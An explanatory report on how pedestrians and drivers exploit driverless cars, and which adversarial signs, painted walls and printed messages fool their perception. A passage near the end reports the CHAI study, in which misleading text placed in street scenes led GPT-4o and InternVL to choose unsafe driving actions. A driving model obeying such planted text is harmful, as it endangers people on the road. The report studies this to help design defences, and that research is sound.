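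When someone tricks a driverless car into stopping and nobody is hurt, the incident leaves much less of a record. Slides in the City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) show that in August 2023 California's regulator was still asking Cruise and Waymo how many times their cars had stopped unexpectedly in the city, and why. To answer, the companies would have had to distinguish stops caused by pranks from those caused by software faults and those made for good reasons.

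There is still no public figure for the rate of deliberate provocations per mile. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a driver and add about 4 million a week, according to Stumpf, but only the operators could supply the number of provocations. Without that number, a rise in viral videos could mean that people are behaving worse or just that there are more robotaxis to bother.

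## Do people take advantage of a car they expect to stop?

In experiments, most people take advantage of a car once they are sure it will stop, usually to save a few seconds or earn a few cents. It is less clear that they do so on real streets. Many people don't trust a driverless car to stop, and at one San Francisco crosswalk the cars often drove past a man who was trying to cross.

Somebody who steps in front of a robotaxi to catch a bus expects the car to brake, as did the man who kept jumping in front of a Cybercab in Austin, though the person catching the bus isn't playing a prank. Researchers have studied people in a hurry much more than people having fun, probably because time and money are easier to measure than amusement.

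### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If neither swerves, they crash, which is worse for both than losing. Game theorists, who study decisions that depend on what others decide, use the game to model disputes in which each side wants the other to give way.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats crossing the street as a game of chicken between a pedestrian and a car. He argues that on most streets, pedestrians give way even when they have the right to go first, because they would come off much worse in a collision and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car would not be drunk or distracted, and it follows the law. Once pedestrians know this, they can cross "with impunity", as he puts it in a summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016),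 as long as the car has enough room to brake.

A good way to win a game of chicken is to seem willing to die rather than lose. A carmaker can't design a car to do that, but a pedestrian can behave erratically, and Millard-Ball thinks pedestrians will benefit from doing so around driverless cars. He expects cyclists to benefit too. Driverless cars might even take advantage of each other, cutting in because the car behind is sure to brake.

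If he is right, driverless cars will be slow in busy city centres, and more people may walk or cycle instead. Cities could put up fences and crack down on jaywalking to keep the cars moving, or they could hand some streets over to pedestrians. He first published the argument in 2016, when there were hardly any driverless cars to observe. In *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, an interview on the mapping company HERE's site, he says the model is "certainly not a prediction", because several outcomes are possible.

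### When does it pay to step out?

In this game, stepping out is worthwhile for the pedestrian if the chance that the car won't stop, multiplied by the harm a collision would do, is smaller than the benefit of not waiting. Pedestrians act on their own estimate of that chance, which may be wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman at the kerb would save 20 seconds by crossing now, and would give up a million seconds, or about twelve days, to avoid a collision. (Most people would surely give up far more.) If she thinks that one human driver in 1,000 would fail to stop, her expected loss from stepping out is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1,000 seconds, much more than the 20 she would save, so she waits. If she thinks that only one driverless car in 100,000 would fail to stop, her expected loss is 10 seconds, so she crosses.

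Making the car stop is worth the risk to her only if the driver fails less than once in 50,000 times. Only one of the two kinds of driver is that reliable, so her choice changes even though she is no ruder or braver in the second case. She would accept a higher risk if she had more to gain, whether because she was late for work or because she found it funny to make a car stop.

Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) do a similar calculation in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, using made-up values in which a crash is a thousand times as bad for the pedestrian as a wait. With those values, walking is better than waiting only if the pedestrian is more than 99.8% sure that the car will yield. Few people could be that sure about a human driver they don't know. Şahin and colleagues add that the calculation is too narrow for real life, because pedestrians also care about fines and what other people think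 of them.

Pedestrians don't know the true probability that a car will stop, so they go by experience. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly through the scooters and Fiats while tourists hesitate and then dash. The residents have learned what local drivers do. People may learn what a robotaxi does more quickly, since all the cars in a fleet drive in much the same way.

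### Why a car that always yields gets nowhere

In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) worked out what the car should do. Their model, called sequential chicken, splits the encounter into a series of turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian choose simultaneously whether to move towards the same point slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). Going slowly loses time, but arriving together is far worse for both.

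Suppose the car is $y$ squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is $x$ squares away. The value of that position, meaning what each side can expect if both play as well as possible from then on, depends on the four positions that could come next:

$$v_{y,x} = \text{value of}\begin{bmatrix} v_{y-1,x-1} & v_{y-1,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,x-1} & v_{y-2,x-2} \end{bmatrix}$$

The first row is the car's choice to go slow, the second is its choice to go fast, and the columns are the pedestrian's choices. The car and the pedestrian always move forward, so the game has to end. A computer can therefore solve it by working backwards from the crossing point.

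When the two are evenly placed, neither has a single best move, so each should choose at random whether to yield, with a probability that rises as they get closer but never reaches certainty. Once only one yields, the tie is broken and the other goes first. Very occasionally, neither yields in time and they collide. Fox and colleagues found that the best strategies must leave some chance of a collision, at least if the two can signal only through their positions.

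If the car always yields, pedestrians have no reason to wait, so on a busy street the car never moves. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot problem". Even a tiny chance that the car won't yield can be enough to prevent it. In the invented example, the woman would wait on the kerb if the car failed to stop more than once in 50,000 times.

But a company that programmed its cars to carry out even a tiny threat would be planning to hit people. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call that unethical and warn that the law might treat a resulting death as premeditated. They look instead for milder penalties that a car could impose more often, such as sounding its horn or coming close enough to make people uncomfortable. They also mention a proposal to spray water at pedestrians who block the car on purpose.

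*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the model on a real one-person vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers crossed the vehicle's path 20 times while its software played sequential chicken. For safety, the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take very small steps, and a passenger could cut the power at any moment. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%.

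So a vehicle that sometimes keeps its speed can make progress, though the experiment didn't compare it with one that always yields. The stakes were also far lower than on a road. The model fitted the volunteers' behaviour best if they valued avoiding a collision at about three seconds of their time, whereas Soni and Fox would expect something like millions of seconds in real traffic.

The passenger had to make three emergency stops during the university experiment. The volunteers involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive if nobody had been there to stop the vehicle.

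### Bullying on a one-lane bridge

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people would bully a cautious car out of its right of way and whether the car could teach them not to.

Participants in the United States played an online game in which they drove towards a one-lane bridge while a self-driving car approached from the other side. Whichever car started closer had the right of way, and each participant started closer in half of the 20 rounds. Each round paid 13 cents, minus one cent for every two seconds the participant took to cross. Participants could therefore earn more by driving onto the bridge out of turn.

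For the 18 people in the control group, the self-driving car was always cautious. If it had the right of way, it started to cross but backed off when the human drove onto the bridge. One control participant called it "completely submissive". The car behaved the same way with the 37 people in the experimental group, except that if they bullied it, it punished them in the next round. About 85% of each group bullied the car at least once.

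The punishment takes its name from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied contests in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best of it. Here the car leads, and it chooses its strategy by this rule:

$$\max_{\pi_A} V_A(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \le \theta$$

In the formula, $\pi_A$ is the car's strategy and $M(\pi_A)$ is the human's best reply to it. $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the expected rewards of the car and the human, and $\theta$ is a cap on the human's expected reward. The car picks the strategy that is best for itself among those that keep the human at or below the cap, even when the human gives the best reply.

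Cooper and colleagues set the cap at two cents, which meant that the car drove to the bridge and crept forward for about 18 seconds, sounding its horn, so the human had to wait. If the human then respected the right of way, the car went back to cooperating. Without a cap, the car's best strategy would have been to bully the human in every round, and the harshest possible punishment would have been to block the bridge forever.

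The punishment stopped nearly half of the bullies straight away. In the control group, all 16 people who bullied the car once did it again. In the experimental group, only 17 of 31 did, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce (p = 0.0016). Most people in the control group knew they were behaving badly. Only 32% called their own driving fair, while 91% called the car's driving fair.

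The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people will take advantage of a car they expect to stop when they get paid for it and nobody can get hurt. No group played against a human driver, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would rather exploit a machine than a person. The horn and the delay also occurred together, so their effects are hard to separate, although participants' comments suggest that the delay mattered more.

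This punishment would be hard to use on a street because it depends on the same two parties meeting again, and a pedestrian who steps in front of a robotaxi may never see that car again. Blocking the road for 18 seconds would also delay everyone behind the car, and it would reward a prankster who wanted the car to stop.

### Delivering pizza in virtual reality

Şahin and colleagues compared automated cars with human drivers. Their 36 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across a simulated street to deliver a pizza. Traffic came in two waves with a gap of about three seconds between them. Participants could cross in the gap, in front of the second wave, or wait until all the cars had gone. In some rounds they earned a bonus only if they didn't wait. The researchers falsely told them that being run over would end the game and cost them their extra pay, which gave them a reason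 to be careful.

The first car after the gap was either automated or driven by a human. Participants knew that the automated cars would always yield and that human drivers might not. They could gesture to a human driver to ask for the right of way, which worked half the time.

| Comparison | Crossed in front of an automated car | Crossed in front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver might not stop | 73% | 26% |
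| Risk about equal | 71% | 72% |

In the first comparison, participants were nearly three times as likely to step out in front of an automated car as in front of a human-driven one. The second comparison excluded trials in which people stepped out without knowing whether the human driver would stop. This made the risk about equal, and the difference disappeared. It seems that participants took advantage of the automated car because it was certain to stop, and that they would have done the same to a human driver if they had been equally certain.

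This second result is less solid than the first. The researchers based it on 524 of the 860 observations from the same experiment, selected partly according to what participants had chosen to do, which may have favoured people who were willing to cross anyway. They had also told participants that automated cars always yield, which people on a street would have to find out for themselves. This was meant to imitate pedestrians who have lived with such cars for years.

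Other people in the scene also made a large difference. In the first set of results, participants crossed 38% of the time when alone but only 16% when a police officer was there, even though the officer intervened in only half of those trials. They crossed 74% of the time when another pedestrian stepped out first, partly because that pedestrian had already stopped the traffic.

A mother and child waiting at the kerb had almost no effect overall on participants' willingness to cross. But when the risk was about equal, their presence made participants less willing to cross in front of a human driver but not in front of an automated car. This is the study's only hint that people felt differently about the automated car itself, and with so many comparisons, it could easily be due to chance.

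### Which drivers push in?

Drivers have less to gain than pedestrians from a car that always stops, because their own car already protects them. Ma and Zhang (2022), in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, used a questionnaire to pick 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers. Because of the pandemic, they showed the drivers recorded videos over Zoom instead of using a driving simulator as planned. In four situations, such as turning left across the path of an oncoming car, participants said whether they would wait or go first, knowing each time whether the other car was automated.

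Ma and Zhang found that aggressive drivers were more willing to push ahead of an automated car than of a human driver, with odds 2.64 times as high. They found no such difference among moderate or defensive drivers, and concluded that aggressive drivers in particular take advantage of automated cars. Their evidence is thin because it comes from what 12 people said they would do and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). A direct test also did not show that the type of car affected the three groups differently.

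In another part of the study, participants imagined following an automated car through traffic. Both aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to say they would overtake, change lanes or honk than they were with a human-driven car. They also felt more anxious and less comfortable. These responses seem more like impatience with a slow driver than an attempt to exploit one, and they suggest that a very cautious car can provoke people who had no plan to bother it.

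### People who hold back

A survey in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where driverless taxis operate, gives slight evidence of the opposite. He, Xia and Dai (2025), in *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles*, asked 223 pedestrians and cyclists to rate from one to five how likely they were to rush across in three situations. In two of the three, they said they were slightly less likely to do so around automated cars. With a vehicle approaching a crosswalk that had no lights, for example, the average score was 3.54 for an automated car and 3.61 for a human driver. The exception was a rush-hour queue with the green signal about to end.

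The differences among pedestrians were small enough to be chance. The differences among 194 drivers were clearer. Drivers were less pushy towards automated cars in four of the five situations and equally pushy in the fifth. But He et al. averaged only the answers from three to five, which excludes everyone who said they were unlikely to do it. The scores therefore measure how keen the willing people were, but not how many there were.

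About 80% of the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers surveyed said they would feel safer with a human than with an automated system handling an emergency. This counts against the forecast that pedestrians will soon dominate the streets, but not against the reasoning behind it, which is that people step into the road when they are confident a car will stop. By that reasoning, people who doubt the car should wait. The survey result probably differs from that of the pizza experiment because Şahin and colleagues had promised their participants that the car would stop.

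They also describe an earlier virtual-reality study of 180 people, in which pedestrians waited longer before crossing when there were automated cars in the traffic. But once some of the teenagers realized that the cars were reacting to them, they moved back and forth on the virtual street to play with the cars.

### Fowler's crosswalk

Pedestrians may have good reason to doubt that a driverless car will stop. In December 2024, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Waymo's cars often failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. He stepped off the kerb more than 20 times to see what the car would do, and it stopped about three times in ten, according to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* Ionescu's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024) reports that in one week Fowler recorded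 more than a dozen cars that didn't stop. Some passed him while he was stuck on the median.

Waymo told Fowler that its software looks for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward movement, and that a car might not stop if the vehicles beside it don't. Fowler replied that California law requires drivers to stop for anyone in a crosswalk, whatever the software predicts. The safety researcher Phil Koopman agreed, and thought that cars that stopped conspicuously might encourage human drivers to do the same.

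The test involved one man at one crosswalk, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour, according to Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*. With so few attempts, the true share of stops could be much higher or lower. Fowler granted that many human drivers don't stop for pedestrians either, so his figure doesn't show that the Waymos were worse. Friends of his had found the cars too careful on quiet streets. Still, the test shows that a driverless car doesn't always stop for someone who steps into the road.

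Fowler could make the cars stop by darting into the street, but he didn't want to do that. His experience supports Millard-Ball's point about erratic behaviour, but unfortunately it also suggests that careful pedestrians may be at a disadvantage. The software may classify a person who pauses to check whether the car will stop as someone who isn't crossing, while the car has to stop for a person who steps out recklessly.

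### What does a more assertive Waymo change?

During 2025, people in San Francisco noticed Waymo's cars driving more boldly. Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product director, confirmed the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo couldn't have expanded in such a busy city without the change. A car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, for example, will now cross a double yellow line to get round it, as a human driver would.

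Bindley describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it to avoid waiting its turn. Assertive driving like this gives other drivers less chance to push in front, so it should discourage the mildest kind of bullying, which relies on the car hesitating.

It may also change what pedestrians believe. If the woman in the invented example thought that one Waymo in 10,000 would fail to stop, her expected loss from crossing would rise from 10 seconds to 100, and she would wait. A few alarming stories might change her mind, even if the cars had become no more dangerous. Waymo said at the time that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers.

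As far as anyone can tell from its public statements, Waymo has not adopted the threat in sequential chicken, which is to accept a small chance of hitting somebody in order to get through. Its cars now set off sooner when it is unclear who should go first, but they still stop for a person who is plainly in the way. Two men trapped Sherman Watson in San Francisco in May 2026, months after the cars had become more assertive.

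The change therefore does little about determined pranksters, and it makes crossing worse for some people who are doing it properly. Marc Schreiber was walking over a crosswalk when a waiting Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. He told Bindley that it had taken him "off guard". SFist's *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. The bolder driving may not have caused them, because Waymo's cars were already driving past Fowler at his crosswalk the year before.

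## Which false signs and pictures fool machines, and which fool people?

People and machines tend to fall for different false signs and pictures. Small changes to a road sign fool mainly machines, not people, although the cars on sale that researchers have tested resisted most of them. A flat picture that looks solid can fool a person or a camera, but it shouldn't fool a sensor that measures distance. Hardly anyone has tried the same trick on both human drivers and cars, so part of this comparison relies on laboratory experiments with pictures.

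### Why a machine misreads what a person reads easily

A classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "stop sign". Engineers show it many labelled pictures, and training adjusts its internal numbers until it usually gives the right label. Because nobody writes rules for what a stop sign looks like, the program can end up relying on any pattern that separates the categories in those pictures, including patterns that people never notice.

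An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. The alteration can be almost invisible, because many tiny effects add up. In the simplest kind of classifier, the score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum:

$$s = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the numbers that make up the picture and $w_i$ is the weight that training gave it. If each number can change by at most $\epsilon$, the score can fall by as much as $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. Changing one number hardly affects the score, but even a small colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the label can change if all the changes push the score the same way. Random specks of the same strength do much less because their effects mostly cancel out.

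Modern classifiers are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but according to one well-known explanation, they still behave enough like one for the effects to accumulate. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) credits this explanation to Goodfellow and colleagues.

People don't seem to add up a picture in this way. According to research cited in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), people rely mainly on shape, while machines depend heavily on texture. A driver also expects a stop sign at a junction and can look again if something seems odd.

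### Altered signs, from the laboratory to cars on sale

The most famous altered sign comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), in which researchers changed a real stop sign so that a classifier would label it as a different sign. The classifier misclassified it in all the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. The classifier was a research model, and no car acted on its output.

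Lu and colleagues replied within months, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). A detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene, as a car must, whereas a classifier only has to name a picture. The two results are compatible, but the reply made the first seem less alarming for traffic.

Small collections of training pictures may also have made some research models unusually easy to fool. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) reports that models trained on one such collection seemed more vulnerable than the others. But *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled the sign reader in a commercially available car. The paper calls this the first success of its kind.

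Results from one car are a poor guide to how others will behave, so Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, borrowed or rented four recent models from best-selling brands in the United States. To protect the manufacturers, they list five candidates (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which four they used. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding a sign from a machine and tried them on stop signs and speed-limit signs, running each of the 30 combinations three times.

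In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car, it failed every time. The methods' overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tried them on unfamiliar systems. The one vulnerable car did worse than many research models, so the low average understates the risk to people who drive it.

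Wang and colleagues think memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even if the researchers took it out of sight for a minute. For these cars, one correct reading is enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an altered sign fools a car 80% of the time on each of ten separate looks. The chance that it fools the car all ten times is

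$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

or about 11%. In reality successive looks resemble each other, so the chance would be higher than that, but still lower than 80%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated older results to allow for memory, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less. The drawback is that a car with this kind of memory would also hold on to a mistaken reading.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it was never fooled, and the car that failed did have it.

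The researchers drove slowly in good light on an empty rooftop car park and judged success by whether the sign appeared on the car's display. A human driver would still have seen the sign through the windscreen. The results don't carry over directly to robotaxis, which can check a permanent sign against a stored map.

Claims from simulators need even more caution. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) describes distorted artwork that looks natural to people but that four research detectors misread. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time under the best conditions. The methods that Wang and colleagues rebuilt had also looked strong before anyone tried them on a range of real cars.

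### When the machine reads the words correctly

A vision-language model takes in pictures and text and answers in text. Some researchers want to use such models for driving because the models' general knowledge might help in situations that the training data didn't cover. But a model that can read may also take a written message in the street as an instruction.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CHAI* with OpenAI's GPT-4o and InternVL, a smaller, openly available model. They showed both models street pictures containing a misleading printed message. They also used pictures from a small robot car's camera, with another robot in the car's way, where the right decision was to stop. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the wrong action the researchers intended.

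| Test | Model | Without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street pictures | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Street pictures | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% to 93% |
| Robot car | InternVL | 17% | 42% to 54% |

The message had a much larger effect on GPT-4o than on InternVL. InternVL made the same mistake fairly often without the message, so the message accounts for only part of its 51% on street pictures. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to misdirect because it reads text better.

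In one example, GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, but still concluded from the printed message that it was safe to go. Unlike the classifier that misread the altered stop sign, GPT-4o read the message correctly but wrongly treated it as a reason to proceed. A human driver would also understand the message, but would be unlikely to drive into the vehicle in front because of it.

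A smaller demonstration suggests that such models don't follow every sign in view. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes tests on edited street scenes in which the user had told a model to drive ahead. The model turned right because of an arrow on an advertisement, but in another scene it drove past a "Road Closed" sign. A version with extra safeguards handled both scenes correctly. Both examples were chosen to illustrate a problem, so they don't show how often it happens.

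None of these tests used a car on sale or a robotaxi, and both models in the larger study are now old. Alvaro Cardenas, one of that study's authors, explained its purpose in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), saying that researchers should anticipate how systems could fail or be misused and design defences before anyone exploits the weakness.

### The stop sign on a shirt

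The best-known trick on a working robotaxi also raises the question of whether a sign has any authority. Jason Carr, a video maker in Arizona, wore a T-shirt printed with a stop sign and filmed Waymo's cars stopping for him. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) dates the reports to May of that year.

In the first video, Carr came out from behind parked cars. Some viewers objected that the Waymo might have stopped because he seemed to be walking into the road, not because of his T-shirt. Carscoops reports that he then tried again from the pavement. Mulach's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* reports that cars stopped in three of these four further tests.

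Four tests are very few, and a car can slow down for someone standing near the kerb. But Mulach reports that the car drove on when Carr walked away or hid the shirt. If it drove on when he hid the shirt but stayed where he was, the sign must have mattered. The viewers' objection was good, but it probably doesn't explain everything in the later videos.

Carr thinks the car took him for a construction worker holding a stop sign. Waymo didn't immediately respond to Carscoops. In a statement about a different incident, included in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix*, the company gave a construction worker with a stop sign as an example of what it prepares its cars to handle. The stored map wouldn't help a car tell Carr from a worker, since neither one's sign is on it.

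So the car may have read the sign correctly and misjudged only who was showing it. Most human drivers would recognise a printed shirt as a joke, though some might brake anyway for a man behaving oddly at the roadside. Ignoring every stop sign worn or held by a person would be a worse mistake, because some of those people are directing traffic.

*Too Afraid to Drive*, a 2022 study by Wan at the University of California, Irvine, examined the planning stage of open-source driving software. Using simulation and recordings from real vehicles, the researchers found nine weaknesses in three programs. Harmless-looking objects beside the road could stop the car or badly disrupt its trip, even if the software misread nothing. Because the objects were real, this belongs with the tricks that exploit caution. A human driver would presumably have driven past.

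### Flat pictures and the painted wall

A camera records a flat picture, and software has to work out how far away everything is. People also have to infer distance, which they do from perspective, shading, familiar sizes, the difference between what their two eyes see, and the way nearby things shift when the viewer moves. A skilled painter can imitate several of these cues. Lidar doesn't use any of them, so it measures the same distance to a wall whatever picture is on it.

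Security researchers call a flat picture a "phantom" when it is used to trick a driver-assistance system into an unwanted reaction (*bAdvertisement*, 2022). In studies from 2019 and 2020, Nassi and colleagues projected pictures of people and road signs, and driver-assistance systems took them for real. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a paper on fooling face recognition, concludes that sharper sensors can make matters worse if they have no defence against such pictures. That seems right for cameras, since a better camera also captures the fake more clearly.

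Far more people know the version by Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer. In 2025 he put up a wall painted to look like the road behind it, as in a Road Runner cartoon, and drove a Tesla Model Y at it using Autopilot, Tesla's basic driver assistance. The Tesla drove through the wall, while a Lexus prototype with lidar stopped in front of it, according to Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall*.

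Tesla's supporters were furious, as Tangermann describes in *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall*. Some claimed Autopilot hadn't been on. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla's own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* points to footage in which Rober switches Autopilot on and it switches itself off a fraction of a second before the impact, when it was too late for the car to stop. In an earlier investigation of Teslas that hit emergency vehicles, NHTSA found that on average Autopilot had "aborted vehicle control less than one second prior to the first impact".

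Electrek considers this a shady practice. One of its readers suggested that a system might reasonably hand control back when it meets something it can't handle, but also suspected that Tesla had its legal liability in mind. Either way, the late switch-off doesn't support the objection, because Autopilot was driving when it should have braked.

A better objection was that Rober hadn't used Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance. Another Tesla owner, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with it. On every attempt, his 2022 Model Y failed to detect his painted wall until it was inches away. A Cybertruck with newer Tesla hardware stopped every time, according to Carscoops. Paul's results support both sides, because the older car failed even with the more advanced software, but the Cybertruck stopped without lidar.

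The two vehicles differed in more than one way, so the test doesn't establish what caused the different results. It also doesn't show how the Cybertruck would handle other pictures. But it does show that cameras can sometimes tell a painted road from a real one.

Rober also put a mannequin in the road. In rain and fog, the Tesla on Autopilot struggled to detect it, whereas the Lexus stopped. Electrek considered these tests more relevant than the painted wall. That seems right, since rain and fog occur naturally and few drivers will ever encounter a painted wall.

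There seems to be no test of how many human drivers would fall for such a wall. Some would probably notice that it didn't shift as a real road does as they approached. But drivers have reacted to cruder pictures. Some swerved around crosswalks painted to look as if they were floating, and a few braked for Philadelphia's flat imitation speed bumps. Lidar would measure a flat road in both cases, but a robotaxi also has cameras. Without a test, nobody outside the companies can be sure what its software would do if only the cameras suggested an obstacle.

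### The same pictures shown to people and machines

In a laboratory, researchers can show people and machines the same picture. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with 38 people. The researchers blurred photographs of animals and vegetables roughly as the human eye does, then altered them to fool ten classifiers at once. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second and asked, for example, whether it was a cat or a dog.

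People made more mistakes with the altered pictures than with the originals. To check whether this was just because the altered pictures were messier, the researchers also turned the alterations upside down before adding them. The upside-down alterations were equally messy but no longer fitted the picture, and they caused fewer mistakes. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 did worse with the altered pictures than with clean ones, and 22 did worse with them than with the upside-down versions. People in a hurry often mistook one altered picture of a spider for a snake.

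People generally saw what was really there when they had enough time, and the effect was modest even when they had almost none. Veerabadran and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later reported what appear to be the same data. They put the increase in errors over the upside-down version at 4 to 9 percentage points. The same kind of alteration fooled classifiers on 57% to 89% of pictures, even though the researchers hadn't used those classifiers to design it.

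Veerabadran and colleagues also tested people without a time limit. In three experiments with about 390 people each, participants compared two nearly identical copies of a photograph and chose, for example, the one that looked more like a cat, even if it showed something else. Their choices matched the classifiers' about 54% of the time in one experiment and 56% in the other two, where guessing would give 50%. People therefore respond to something in the alterations. But choosing the more cat-like of two pictures is very different from seeing a cat, and these results don't suggest that a driver would misread a sign.

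People can guess better than chance how a machine will label some of the pictures that fool it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people strange patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Given the machine's label and a random one, participants picked the machine's 74% of the time. When other participants chose among 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance.

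That second figure exaggerates how much people agreed with the machine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the results and found that people had picked the machine's label for only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. Zhou and Firestone had counted how many people beat chance, and that measure would have counted about 45% of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the machine.

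Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were guessing from colours and simple shapes. For a pattern with a bright orange curve, which the classifier had labelled a volcano, they offered people a lighter, a missile and a table lamp as alternatives. Across ten pictures with similarly plausible alternatives, agreement with the classifier fell to 28.5%, from about 50% with random alternatives. Guessing would give 25%. People can apparently see why a classifier might choose "volcano", but not why its confidence was so high.

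Of the pictures Zhou and Firestone tested, altered handwritten digits are the most relevant to road signs, since they mention the danger of a machine reading a speed limit of 45 as 75. Participants tried to name the wrong digit the machine had read. On average, they were right 16% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. People mostly still see the original number, which helps them when they are driving, but if the car misreads the sign, they may not know why it is speeding up.

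Better training hasn't made machines see as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four classifiers that had been trained to resist small alterations to pictures. They generated 1,008 pictures, each designed to make two of the classifiers confidently disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86% of the time.

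The figure of one half is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks, because the four scores had to average 50%. The two classifiers always disagreed, so whenever a person sided with one, the other was wrong. A fairer comparison uses 17 other hardened classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. Individual people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with these classifiers 67% of the time, which is a smaller but still substantial gap.

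### Fooling both, only machines or only people

Tricks that fool only people are the hardest to find in this research. Elsayed and colleagues cite one possible example, from a 2017 paper by Eckstein and colleagues titled *Humans, but not deep neural networks, often miss giant targets in scenes*. People expect objects to be a certain size and can overlook one that is far too large, whereas a classifier without that expectation may find it. Relying on context helps people avoid being fooled by odd-looking stop signs, but it can evidently also make them miss objects.

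Borji altered photographs so heavily that people could hardly recognise them, but the classifier still identified them correctly with full confidence. This worked only for the classifier he had used to make the pictures. A separately trained one got just 49% of the most heavily altered small photographs right, so the results don't show that machines in general can recognise such pictures. Only five people took part in the human test.

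Some false signs might fool both machines and people. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a survey of 121 people who judged pictures designed to make a machine detect a sign that people wouldn't see. One picture contained the word "STOP", and 68% of participants took it for a stop sign. People apparently rely on the word more than on anything else.

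The table sorts the main cases, and some of the placings are judgements rather than results.

| Trick | Effect on machines | Effect on people | Best placed under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs | Fooled research models often, and one of four cars on sale in two set-ups | Usually little, if they have time to look | Only machines |
| Misleading printed messages | Misdirected two vision-language models | No test, but probably little | Only machines |
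| Stop sign on a shirt | Stopped Waymos in three of four repeat tests | No test, but probably little | Only machines |
| Painted wall | Fooled two Teslas, but not a newer one or a car with lidar | No test | Some cameras, perhaps some people |
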